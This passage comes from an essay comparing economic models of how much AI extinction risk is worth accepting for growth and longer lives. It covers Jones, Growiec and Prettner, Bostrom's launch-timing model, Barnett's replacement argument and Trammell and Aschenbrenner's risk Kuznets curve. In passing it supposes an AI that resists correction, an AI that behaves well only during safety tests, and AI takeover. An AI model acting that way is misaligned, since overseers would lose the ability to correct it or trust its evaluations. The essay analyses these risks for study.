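With exactly log utility, infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. With γ = 2, infinite wealth raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so it would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, even if the alternative were no growth at all. Since ordinary growth would also move people toward that limit, though more slowly, the acceptable risk falls by half, to 7.1%. In Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones said that 10% growth would be just as good as a singularity, because everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates.

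The acceptable risk falls further if people give more weight to the future. The 7.1% figure assumes an effective discount rate of 2%, half of which comes from the death rate. At a rate of 0.55% the acceptable risk is 3.1%, and at 0.1% it would be 0.7%. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does, because infinite wealth only brings forward a level of well-being that ordinary growth would eventually approach, while extinction lasts forever. If utility is bounded and the future isn't discounted, a planner who sees AI only as a source of wealth will accept almost as little extinction risk as a follower of maxipok.

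In Jones's model, longer lives justify more extinction risk than higher consumption does because they don't have diminishing returns. He describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A 25% risk of extinction would cancel that gain, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to about 25%, and higher consumption raises that limit slightly.

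In this case, giving more weight to the future increases the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the highest risk worth taking for a singularity with longer lives rises to 91% with γ = 2 or 3. This happens because he keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He says the conclusion doesn't depend on that. In his example where the same number of people are born every year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. That is still enormous, but much less than 91%, so the size of the acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumption about births.

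In both cases, much of the benefit comes from having more people alive at any time. A total utilitarian would be just as pleased if AI doubled the number of births without changing life expectancy. Someone who cares about average well-being, or who thinks the planet should support a fixed number of people, would have less reason to take the risk. Bostrom's 2026 model avoids this issue by counting only the extra years that people alive today might gain.

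Houlden extends Jones's first model to the case where AI also makes the population grow at a rate n. Society should then stop using the AI when the value of a year of life reaches g/(δ − n), so population growth offsets extinction risk. For example, an AI with a yearly risk of 2% isn't worth starting without population growth, but if it also increases the population by 1% a year, someone with log utility would run it for 40 years and accept a total risk of 55%. If n is at least as large as δ, they would never switch it off. Houlden notes that expected-value reasoning likewise recommends repeatedly gambling on a 50-50 chance of extinction or slightly more than doubling total welfare. Bounded utility from consumption doesn't protect against Bankman-Fried's conclusion when the gain is more people.

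### How much a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach much stricter conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with AI growth of up to 40%. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30%, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5, which they consider realistic. They find that deploying the AI is worthwhile only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. They report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of AI catastrophe of about 10–25%.

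They also find that AI would be worth deploying even if it were certain to cause extinction, as long as humanity had at least 196 years left. This is close to the 0.28% limit, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything more than 196 years away has only 0.28% of the total weight. With log utility, a planner would accept certain extinction after 42 years. Anyone who shares Bostrom's or Cowen's objection to discounting well-being should reject these results.

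Another danger is an AI that begins with good goals but resists correction when they turn out to be flawed. If this led to extinction after 50 years, Growiec and Prettner would accept a probability of up to 1.2%. Finally, they let the yearly risk rise with consumption, assuming that faster growth creates more dangerous side effects. If that risk has no upper limit and γ = 1.5, AI is never worth deploying.

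The 0.28% figure depends heavily on how much a year of life is worth. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, so if average consumption is about $47,000 a year, the minimum is about one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, that ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

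We can rerun their main case with Jones's value of six and leave everything else the same:

| Curvature | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | If a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 45% | 59% |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| γ = 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Even with the same curvature, growth rates and discount rate, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 16%. Growiec and Prettner say their results hold for a wide range of parameters, but they don't vary this one. Jones's number is better supported, since economists can observe what people pay to avoid a small risk of death. With his number, AI would still have to be much safer than some forecasts suggest, but not "almost" completely safe.

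### Whether ordinary choices can measure extinction

The evidence for Jones's number comes from people who accept riskier jobs for higher pay. They are considering a small chance of their own death, in a world that will continue without them, rather than a chance of extinction. In Jones's model, a policy that kills a random 10% of the population is exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that treating extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason for treating extinction as worse, which is that a population can replace individuals who die but can't recover if everyone dies at once.

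Estimates of curvature have a similar weakness, because economists infer γ from ordinary decisions, such as how people save or respond to changes in pay, and these rarely involve anything like a 55-fold rise in consumption. The standard formula also uses one number for both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much they dislike risk. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same number applies to decisions about extinction, and suggest a more general formula that separates the two attitudes.

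The assumption that utility has a fixed limit might also be wrong. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products could raise the limit. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics, so unlimited wealth is worth more today than it was then. Suppose AI led to new products that raised the limit from 7 to 14 when γ = 2. Compared with no growth, infinite wealth would then justify a risk of 57% instead of 14%. But if people would eventually invent the same products without AI, through slower research, the gain would again be temporary.

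The worst outcome in all these models is death, so they leave out futures worse than extinction. Jones also leaves out permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as a catastrophe too. But the models may overstate the danger in another respect. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that research of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. If there is a 20% chance that an AI is misaligned, but only half of misaligned AIs would kill everyone, the extinction risk is 10% rather than 20%.

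Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration, and he told Stanford GSB Insights that none of his results are predictions or recommendations. In his model, someone with log utility runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% but never turns it on if the risk is 2%. Until people can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, the model can't be used to decide whether to deploy a particular AI.

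### Waiting or paying for a safer AI

So far the only choice considered has been whether to take the risk as it stands. Jones points out that it may be better to delay AI until researchers can no longer make it much safer, then apply a calculation like his. Houlden models such a pause, assuming the economy grows at 2% in the meantime. In the most favorable case, a six-month pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%.

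Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if each year of waiting lowers the AI's yearly risk by about 10% or 20%. At the slower rate, five years of waiting would reduce a 1% yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years would reduce it to 0.27%. In the original results, pausing was best only when safety improved quickly and either curvature was weak or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had an error. It would find a pause length that was better than similar lengths but miss better ones further away. With the corrected code, pausing was best in more cases.

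With stronger curvature, a long pause can greatly increase the benefit of using AI. Suppose γ = 2, the discount rate is 1%, AI raises growth to 30%, and its yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. If society deploys the AI immediately, it should switch the AI off after about a year, and the benefit over never using AI is small. The best plan is to wait about 25 years and then run the AI for seven or eight, which makes the benefit about seven times as large. Waiting loses little because people keep getting richer at 2% a year, and the safer AI can run for much longer. But as Houlden says, a pause achieves this only if people use the time to make AI safer.

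Society could also spend money on reducing the risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with log utility and AI growth of 30%, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even after that sacrifice, 30% growth would return consumption to its original level in about seven years. It would also be worth delaying AI by up to about eight years to eliminate the risk. With γ = 1.5 and their high value of life, never deploying AI loses only 0.28% of welfare, so any delay would be worthwhile.

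Jones's estimates of how much to spend are more modest. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of dying. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. This calculation counts only people's concern for their own survival and gives no value to future generations.

How much society should spend on reducing extinction risk depends on how well the spending works. Jones ran ten million simulations with an extinction risk between 0% and 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how much of that risk spending could remove. The best amount to spend averaged 8% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was too small or spending could do too little to reduce it. Adding modest concern for future generations raised the average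 to 18%.

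## The case for speed that counts only people alive today

In Jones's models, longer lives justified far more extinction risk than higher consumption did. Bostrom had already noticed in 2003 how much the prospect of longer lives could matter. Most of *Astronomical Waste* argues that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, but its last part finds the answer less clear for a utilitarian who holds the person-affecting view.

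This case for speed depends on whether anyone alive today could live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. If nobody could, neither safety nor speed automatically comes first. But Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to rule out anyone living that long. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he thought people should give at least a 1% chance to the necessary breakthroughs arriving within current lifetimes.

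People who lived to see advanced technologies could gain an enormous amount. Bostrom grants that extra money does little for someone whose basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no reason to assume that these quickly lose their value. A 1% chance of living for a billion years equals ten million expected years of life.

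For a utilitarian who counts only people alive today, reaching space matters only if those people live to see it. A delay that lowers the risk of extinction also means more of them die of old age first, so this utilitarian has to weigh one risk of death against the other. The 2003 paper doesn't quantify this trade-off, but Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence does.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

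Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die of severe heart disease without it. He thinks this fits better than the comparison some critics make to Russian roulette, where a person can avoid the danger by not playing. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

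His simplest model allows only two choices, which are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

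(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400.

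The argument holds even if people would live far less than 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, a risk of up to 33% would still be acceptable under the formula. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67%.

But average life expectancy doesn't show who benefits. Suppose only one person in ten receives the life-extending treatment. The average is then 176 years, and the formula justifies a 77% risk, even though nine-tenths of humanity would be risking their lives for nothing. Bostrom also notes that x can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the formula justifies a launch that is certain to kill 96% of people, provided the rest live for 1,400 years, an outcome few people would accept.

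### How long to wait

People can also launch later, once AI is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate r, while people keep dying at the rate m₀. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this works out at about 19%. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait nine years for it to fall that far, and someone who starts below 19% should launch immediately. The table gives some of Bostrom's results:

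| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it barely improves, waiting usually isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

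Current estimates of the risk vary widely. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts think the chance is around 10%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Someone who accepts the 5% figure should wait a few months at most, but someone who agrees with Irving should usually wait years.

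A follower of maxipok would use almost the same formula, with the background risk of extinction, h, in place of individual deaths. They would launch once the remaining risk falls to h/(h + r). With the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year for h and the same 10% rate of safety progress for r, that threshold is just under 1%. Starting from 50%, they would wait about 38 years instead of nine. Most of the disagreement is about whether the danger of waiting is 2.5% a year, from ordinary deaths, or 0.1%, from extinction.

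The 2.5% figure is too high for the next few decades. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die next year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The model converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant annual risk, but most deaths come late in life. At 0.8%, the risk threshold for launching falls from 19% to about 6%, and a 20% risk today justifies waiting about a decade instead of eight months. This is still much less patient than maxipok, but much more cautious than launching as soon as possible.

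### If later years count for less

In Bostrom's basic model, people who care less about their own distant future than about the next few years should be more cautious about AI, because most of the 1,400 years lie far away while the risk of dying is immediate. A discount rate of 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%. It also raises the best delay from zero to 29 years if the risk is 50% and safety work removes only 1% of it each year.

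Discounting favors launching sooner if life after superintelligence would be far better than life today, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner. But even if that life were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate should wait until the risk is below 34% if it falls by 10% a year, because waiting makes them more likely to get that life at all.

Extra years might also matter less to people who already expect to live for centuries. Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, which comes from research on how people value the length of their lives. Someone with this curvature would accept a 50% risk of death only if surviving meant living about two and a half times as long. Yet when surviving would extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, this curvature lowers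 the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%.

That small change depends on applying evidence about ordinary lifespans to lives 20 times as long, and nobody has observed how much people value their 900th year. Someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should refuse any risk above 50%.

Some people believe about 70 years of life is enough and later years add little, a position Bostrom calls the "full cup." He replies that old age seems unappealing now because it often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Many old people want more time even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

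### Priority for the worst off

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with five years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

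Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that it favors an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor all have reasons to hurry. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

One could object that the young are worse off because they have had less life so far. Bostrom asks us to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

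The argument for helping the poor depends on the poor getting the treatment. If rich countries got it decades earlier, the world's poorest people would face the full risk of the launch, and many would die before the treatment reached them.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have an AGI, they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, followed by much slower gains as the easier problems run out.

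If that is right, a pause is most useful just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely. In some of his scenarios, reaching AGI sooner is also worthwhile, because rapid safety progress then starts earlier. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many of the scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

He also models safety tests that can change the launch date. Suppose people have no idea how dangerous a new AGI is and give equal weight to seven possibilities, from a 1% risk to a 99% risk. The first test comes after safety work has removed a fifth of the risk, when the average estimate is 40%. In the model, a system with a 40% risk fails the test 40% of the time. Passing lowers the estimate to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. It makes sense to launch soon after a run of passes and keep working after a run of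 failures. The tests wouldn't work if a dangerous AI could recognize them and behave well only during them.

The advice also assumes that someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead time for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says the leading developers are only a few months apart. If they all hurry toward AGI, the one in front may have no time left for the pause that the advice relies on for safety.

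A longer government pause has different dangers. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate while it lasts, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. The pause could also become permanent if people decide on each new launch date to wait a little longer, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy made a similar argument about money in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (November 30, 2026). Heavy investment is driving AI forward, wolajacy argued, and a pause would scare investors away and probably stop progress for a long time. The person-affecting argument depends heavily on predictions like this. If a pause now would mean that nobody alive ever benefits from superintelligence, the choice is again between now and never, and the 97% limit on acceptable risk applies. If a pause would end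 after ten years, the acceptable risk is far lower, so the 97% figure can't be used to argue against a temporary pause.

Bostrom doesn't offer this as his overall verdict, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers and says that choosing the best date all things considered would mean weighing other important factors. He leaves the impersonal view for later work that "might never get done" and sets aside more unusual questions, including whether digital minds have moral status.

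### If AI replaced humanity

Bostrom reaches his conclusion by leaving out the distant future. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that the distant future may not depend on whether humanity survives AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would probably leave space unsettled, but an AI capable of killing everyone could presumably build its own civilization and settle space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he thinks civilization would still spread through space.

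On this view, we should weigh the lives that AI might end against the lives that it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Simple arithmetic supports both judgments, at least if AI would prevent nearly all deaths soon after it arrived:

- A one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths at the current rate. Reducing the risk by ten points would save 800 million expected lives.
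- A ten-year delay would lead to 620 million deaths, somewhat fewer than the "nearly a billion" Barnett mentions. Reducing the risk by one point would save only 80 million expected lives.

One percentage point of risk is therefore worth about 15 months of delay. By Bostrom's impersonal calculation, it is worth ten million years.

Barnett is right about the ten-year delay only if AI would prevent more than about one in eight deaths. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's essay, doubts that medical benefits would come quickly, because a new drug takes at least seven years to win approval even if an AI designs it instantly. Many people would die during those seven years, but delaying AI by ten years would still delay the cures by ten years.

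Barnett also thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good reason to deploy weaker AI systems and learn from them, but a poor reason to hurry. A faster rollout leaves less time to notice and fix each problem, and people couldn't fix a mistake that killed everyone.

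### Whether the successors would be as good

Some AI catastrophes would leave no successor. Toby Tremlett, another commenter on Barnett's essay, points out that someone could use AI to create a biological weapon before AI systems can maintain themselves. If everyone died, the power plants would fail and the AI would stop running too. That would be the kind of extinction that concerned Bostrom in 2003.

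If the AI did survive, its civilization might have no conscious members. Barnett considers this worry confused, because it assumes without justification that biological brains have some special quality computers can't reproduce. But his argument works only if he is nearly certain that the worry is wrong. He assumes the cosmic future would contain at least 10^23 lives. If there is even a 10% chance that the AI's civilization would have no moral value, replacing humanity would lose 10^22 lives in expectation, more than a trillion times the number of people alive today.

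Conscious successors might also produce a better or worse future than humans would. The commenter Denkenberger argues that the two futures are very unlikely to be equally valuable, and that with so much at stake, even a difference of one part in a billion would matter more than everyone alive today.

Barnett replies that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone it. If humans will lose control eventually, preventing a takeover now would give them a little more time on Earth and make no difference to the next billion years. Denkenberger answers that Barnett would have to be almost completely sure of this. If there were a 1% chance that preventing a takeover would keep humans in control permanently, and a human future would be 1% better than an AI future, preventing it would be worth 10^19 lives.

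That calculation assumes the human future would be better. Someone who has no idea, and so considers the AI's future equally likely to be the better one, should expect no long-term gain from preventing replacement. Barnett's case is strongest here. He doubts anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years when experts can't agree on the effects of housing rules over 20 years. But complete ignorance is hard to defend when people can influence what an AI values. An AI that developers have taught to care about others seems more likely to create a good future than one that killed everybody to get what it wanted.

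### Consent and what people want

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who has long written about AI risk, was shocked that Bostrom had written a paper that mostly favors moving fast. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. He doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

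Bostrom's own analogy supports this objection. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that would almost certainly help, and a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people at once. A defender of speed can reply that the people who die during a delay didn't agree to it either, but putting others in danger usually requires much stronger permission than leaving them as they are. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it would be safe.

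Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000, and he does not favor the paternalism of telling them they are confused about their own interests. Societies also spend little on research into slowing aging, which would be a much higher priority if people valued an extra thousand years as highly as the model assumes.

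Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström says that he cares about future generations, and Bostrom's model leaves this preference out. We can add it to the now-or-never choice. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would certainly survive, and that a person cares about its survival as much as about K extra years of their own life. They should then accept a risk of up to:

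1 − (40 + K)/(1,400 + K)

If K is 40, meaning that people would be barely willing to give up the rest of their present life to save humanity, the limit falls only from 97% to 94%. If K is 1,400, it falls to 49%. Even a strong attachment to humanity's survival changes the result little if people really value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. The objection that they may not value the years this way is therefore more damaging.

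The result changes if concern for the future grows with the number of people in it. Bostrom's Earth-only future contains 10^16 lives. If each has one-millionth of the weight of a person alive today, together they count as much as ten billion people, more than are alive now. Extinction would then be more than twice as bad as it is on the person-affecting view. With a weight of one-thousandth, it would be more than a thousand times as bad.

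Person-affecting views also face the non-identity problem. They seem to allow someone to create a person with a barely good life when they could have created a different person with a wonderful one, since neither choice makes anyone worse off. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, a growing number of philosophers accept this conclusion, while others have built versions of the view that avoid it. If a hasty AI launch gave everyone alive today a long and happy life but left all later generations with lives barely worth living, those who accept this conclusion would have no complaint to make on behalf of those later generations.

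## When faster growth lowers total risk

In both Jones's models and Bostrom's 2026 paper, getting something good sooner means accepting a risk of extinction. But growth might also reduce that risk. If it reduced the risk enough, followers of maxipok and growth maximizers would both want faster growth.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner give the most developed version of this argument. They object that economists usually study the problem in models where stagnation carries no risk, even though dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. A society growing more slowly than that could become both richer and safer by speeding up.

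### Less time in danger

Suppose the current stage of technology carries a 0.5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and the next stage is safe. If humanity takes 100 years to get through the dangerous stage, the total risk is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. If it takes 50 years, the total is about 22%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), extends this to any number of stages. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk at that level, and A′ the speed at which technology advances. Total exposure to risk is then:

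X = ∫ δ(A)/A′ dA

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Since 1/A′ is the time spent at each level, doubling the speed everywhere halves X.

In this simple model, speeding up never makes an eventual catastrophe more likely. If X is finite, moving faster reduces it. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary speedup changes only the date. Stopping permanently guarantees catastrophe, because the yearly risk then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

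Faster progress can still look like a mistake to people living through it. Suppose technology passes through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.1% and then one with 0.5%, each lasting 100 years, before the world becomes safe. At double speed, each stage lasts 50 years. During the first century, the fast world faces a 26% risk and the slow world only 10%. But the fast world is then safe, while the slow world must still go through the riskier stage, which brings its total risk to 45%.

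Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in slides for a January 2025 talk that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people who care most about the distant future are the most cautious.

### Why wealth might buy safety

The argument so far doesn't explain why the yearly risk should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that technology has probably made the world more dangerous, and further advances might continue the trend. But they argue that safety is a luxury. As in Jones's models, richer people value their lives more relative to extra consumption, so they should be willing to give up more for safety.

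In the 2024 version, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky kinds of production. The yearly risk is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant. Because α is positive, better technology increases the risk if society doesn't respond. The authors also assume that β is larger than α, so a society could lower its risk by freezing consumption and putting all further growth into safety.

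A planner chooses x to maximize people's discounted well-being. At first consumption is too valuable to sacrifice, so the planner sacrifices none of it and the risk rises. Later the planner sacrifices more and more consumption, and the risk falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

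Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is greater than 1, the yearly risk eventually shrinks exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. With log utility (γ = 1), it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all future years is infinite, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's yearly risk is about 0.1%. The risk peaks at just under 0.2% about 25 years from now, then declines, eventually halving about every 170 years. Humanity's chance of survival from today is about 65%, and more than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

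If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's exchange rate, that is worth seven million years of delay, so a follower of maxipok should welcome the jump, almost entirely for its effect on safety. But the gain is small compared with common estimates of the risk from AI. If the jump added a one-off risk of just over 1%, the benefit would disappear.

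The result also requires growth to continue. With the simulation's inputs, humanity can survive indefinitely only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth is fast enough, but growth proportional to the cube of time, which Ord suggested for a civilization spreading through space, is not. If growth stopped 500 years from now, the yearly risk would stay at roughly 0.02%, and civilization would last about another 5,000 years on average, far short of a billion.

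### When each advance is the danger

Some technologies are dangerous mainly at the moment people develop them. Suppose ten experiments each have a 1% chance of ending civilization. The total risk is 9.6% whether scientists run them over ten years or a hundred, so postponing the experiments wouldn't reduce it, though canceling them would.

If haste makes each experiment more dangerous, speed can increase the total. Let a be humanity's exposure to risks that build up over time, and b its exposure to risks from new advances, both at today's pace. Suppose also that doubling the pace doubles the danger of each advance. At s times today's pace, total exposure is:

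a/s + b × s

This is smallest when s = √(a/b). The table shows the total risk in two worlds that are equally dangerous at today's pace:

| Pace of progress | Danger mostly from time (a = 0.5, b = 0.1) | Danger mostly from advances (a = 0.1, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 65% | 36% |
| Today's | 45% | 45% |
| Twice today's | 36% | 65% |
| Four times today's | 41% | 87% |

The safest pace is about 2.2 times today's in the first world and 0.45 times today's in the second. Both rates are positive, which matches a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that says the risk-minimizing growth rate may be finite but stays positive as long as the passage of time carries any risk. A positive rate can still be much slower than today's, so this result is not an argument against slowing down.

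With good policy, faster growth lowers total risk in more cases. Some precautions, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once, so they are more worthwhile when the experiments happen together. Others, such as safety equipment for each laboratory, don't have this advantage.

Whether faster growth lowers total risk depends largely on how dangerous it would be to wait. In a 2020 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, Trammell supposed for illustration that the current risk was 1% per century, and guessed that most of it came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. Ord's estimate for the whole century is far higher because it includes technologies that don't exist yet. At 1% per century, a ten-year pause would add only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so even a modest improvement in AI safety would justify it. At the simulation's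 0.1% a year, the same pause would add about one percentage point.

### Who pays for safety

According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's early model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth itself. If so, a society might become rich enough to want safety but still be unable to pay for it.

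Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that they believe their newer model withstands his criticism. The model does let technology raise the risk directly, but by setting β above α, they still assume that sacrificing consumption can always reduce the risk faster than technology raises it.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends the link to production by arguing that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage until someone uses them. This is persuasive for nuclear arsenals, which take a large industrial effort to build, but less so for superintelligence, because one badly designed system might be enough to do the damage.

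A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the post where Aschenbrenner shared his first draft, quotes a more damaging objection from the existential risk researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman argues that treating safety policy as a single decision by the whole world removes nearly all of the problem. A world that decided this way would have no nuclear weapons and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. Real countries bear only part of the harm they risk, and however rich they become, they build dangerous technologies because they fear being conquered.

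We can use the 2024 simulation to estimate the effect of the first problem. Suppose the world consists of 25 equal countries, each causing a twenty-fifth of the risk and counting only its own losses. Each then considers only 4% of the benefit of its precautions. With the other inputs unchanged, the yearly risk keeps rising for nearly 150 years instead of 25 and peaks at about 2%. Humanity's chance of survival falls from 65% to about 1%. Faster growth would still help, but a ten-year jump would raise that chance by only about 0.01 percentage points, while full cooperation would raise it by 64.

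An arms race is worse, because if rivals spend their extra wealth on weapons and none of it on safety, the yearly risk doesn't fall and growth only brings the catastrophe forward.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and divide the yearly risk by roughly the square of the time elapsed. The total risk is finite if the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, but catastrophe becomes certain if faster progress makes the danger grow with time to the power of 1.5.

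They also say their paper isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Their case for growth therefore relies largely on regulation that, they say, Andreessen may not want at all. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, written with input from Trammell, concluded that the paper's first draft shouldn't change anyone's views much.

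### Speeding up protection first

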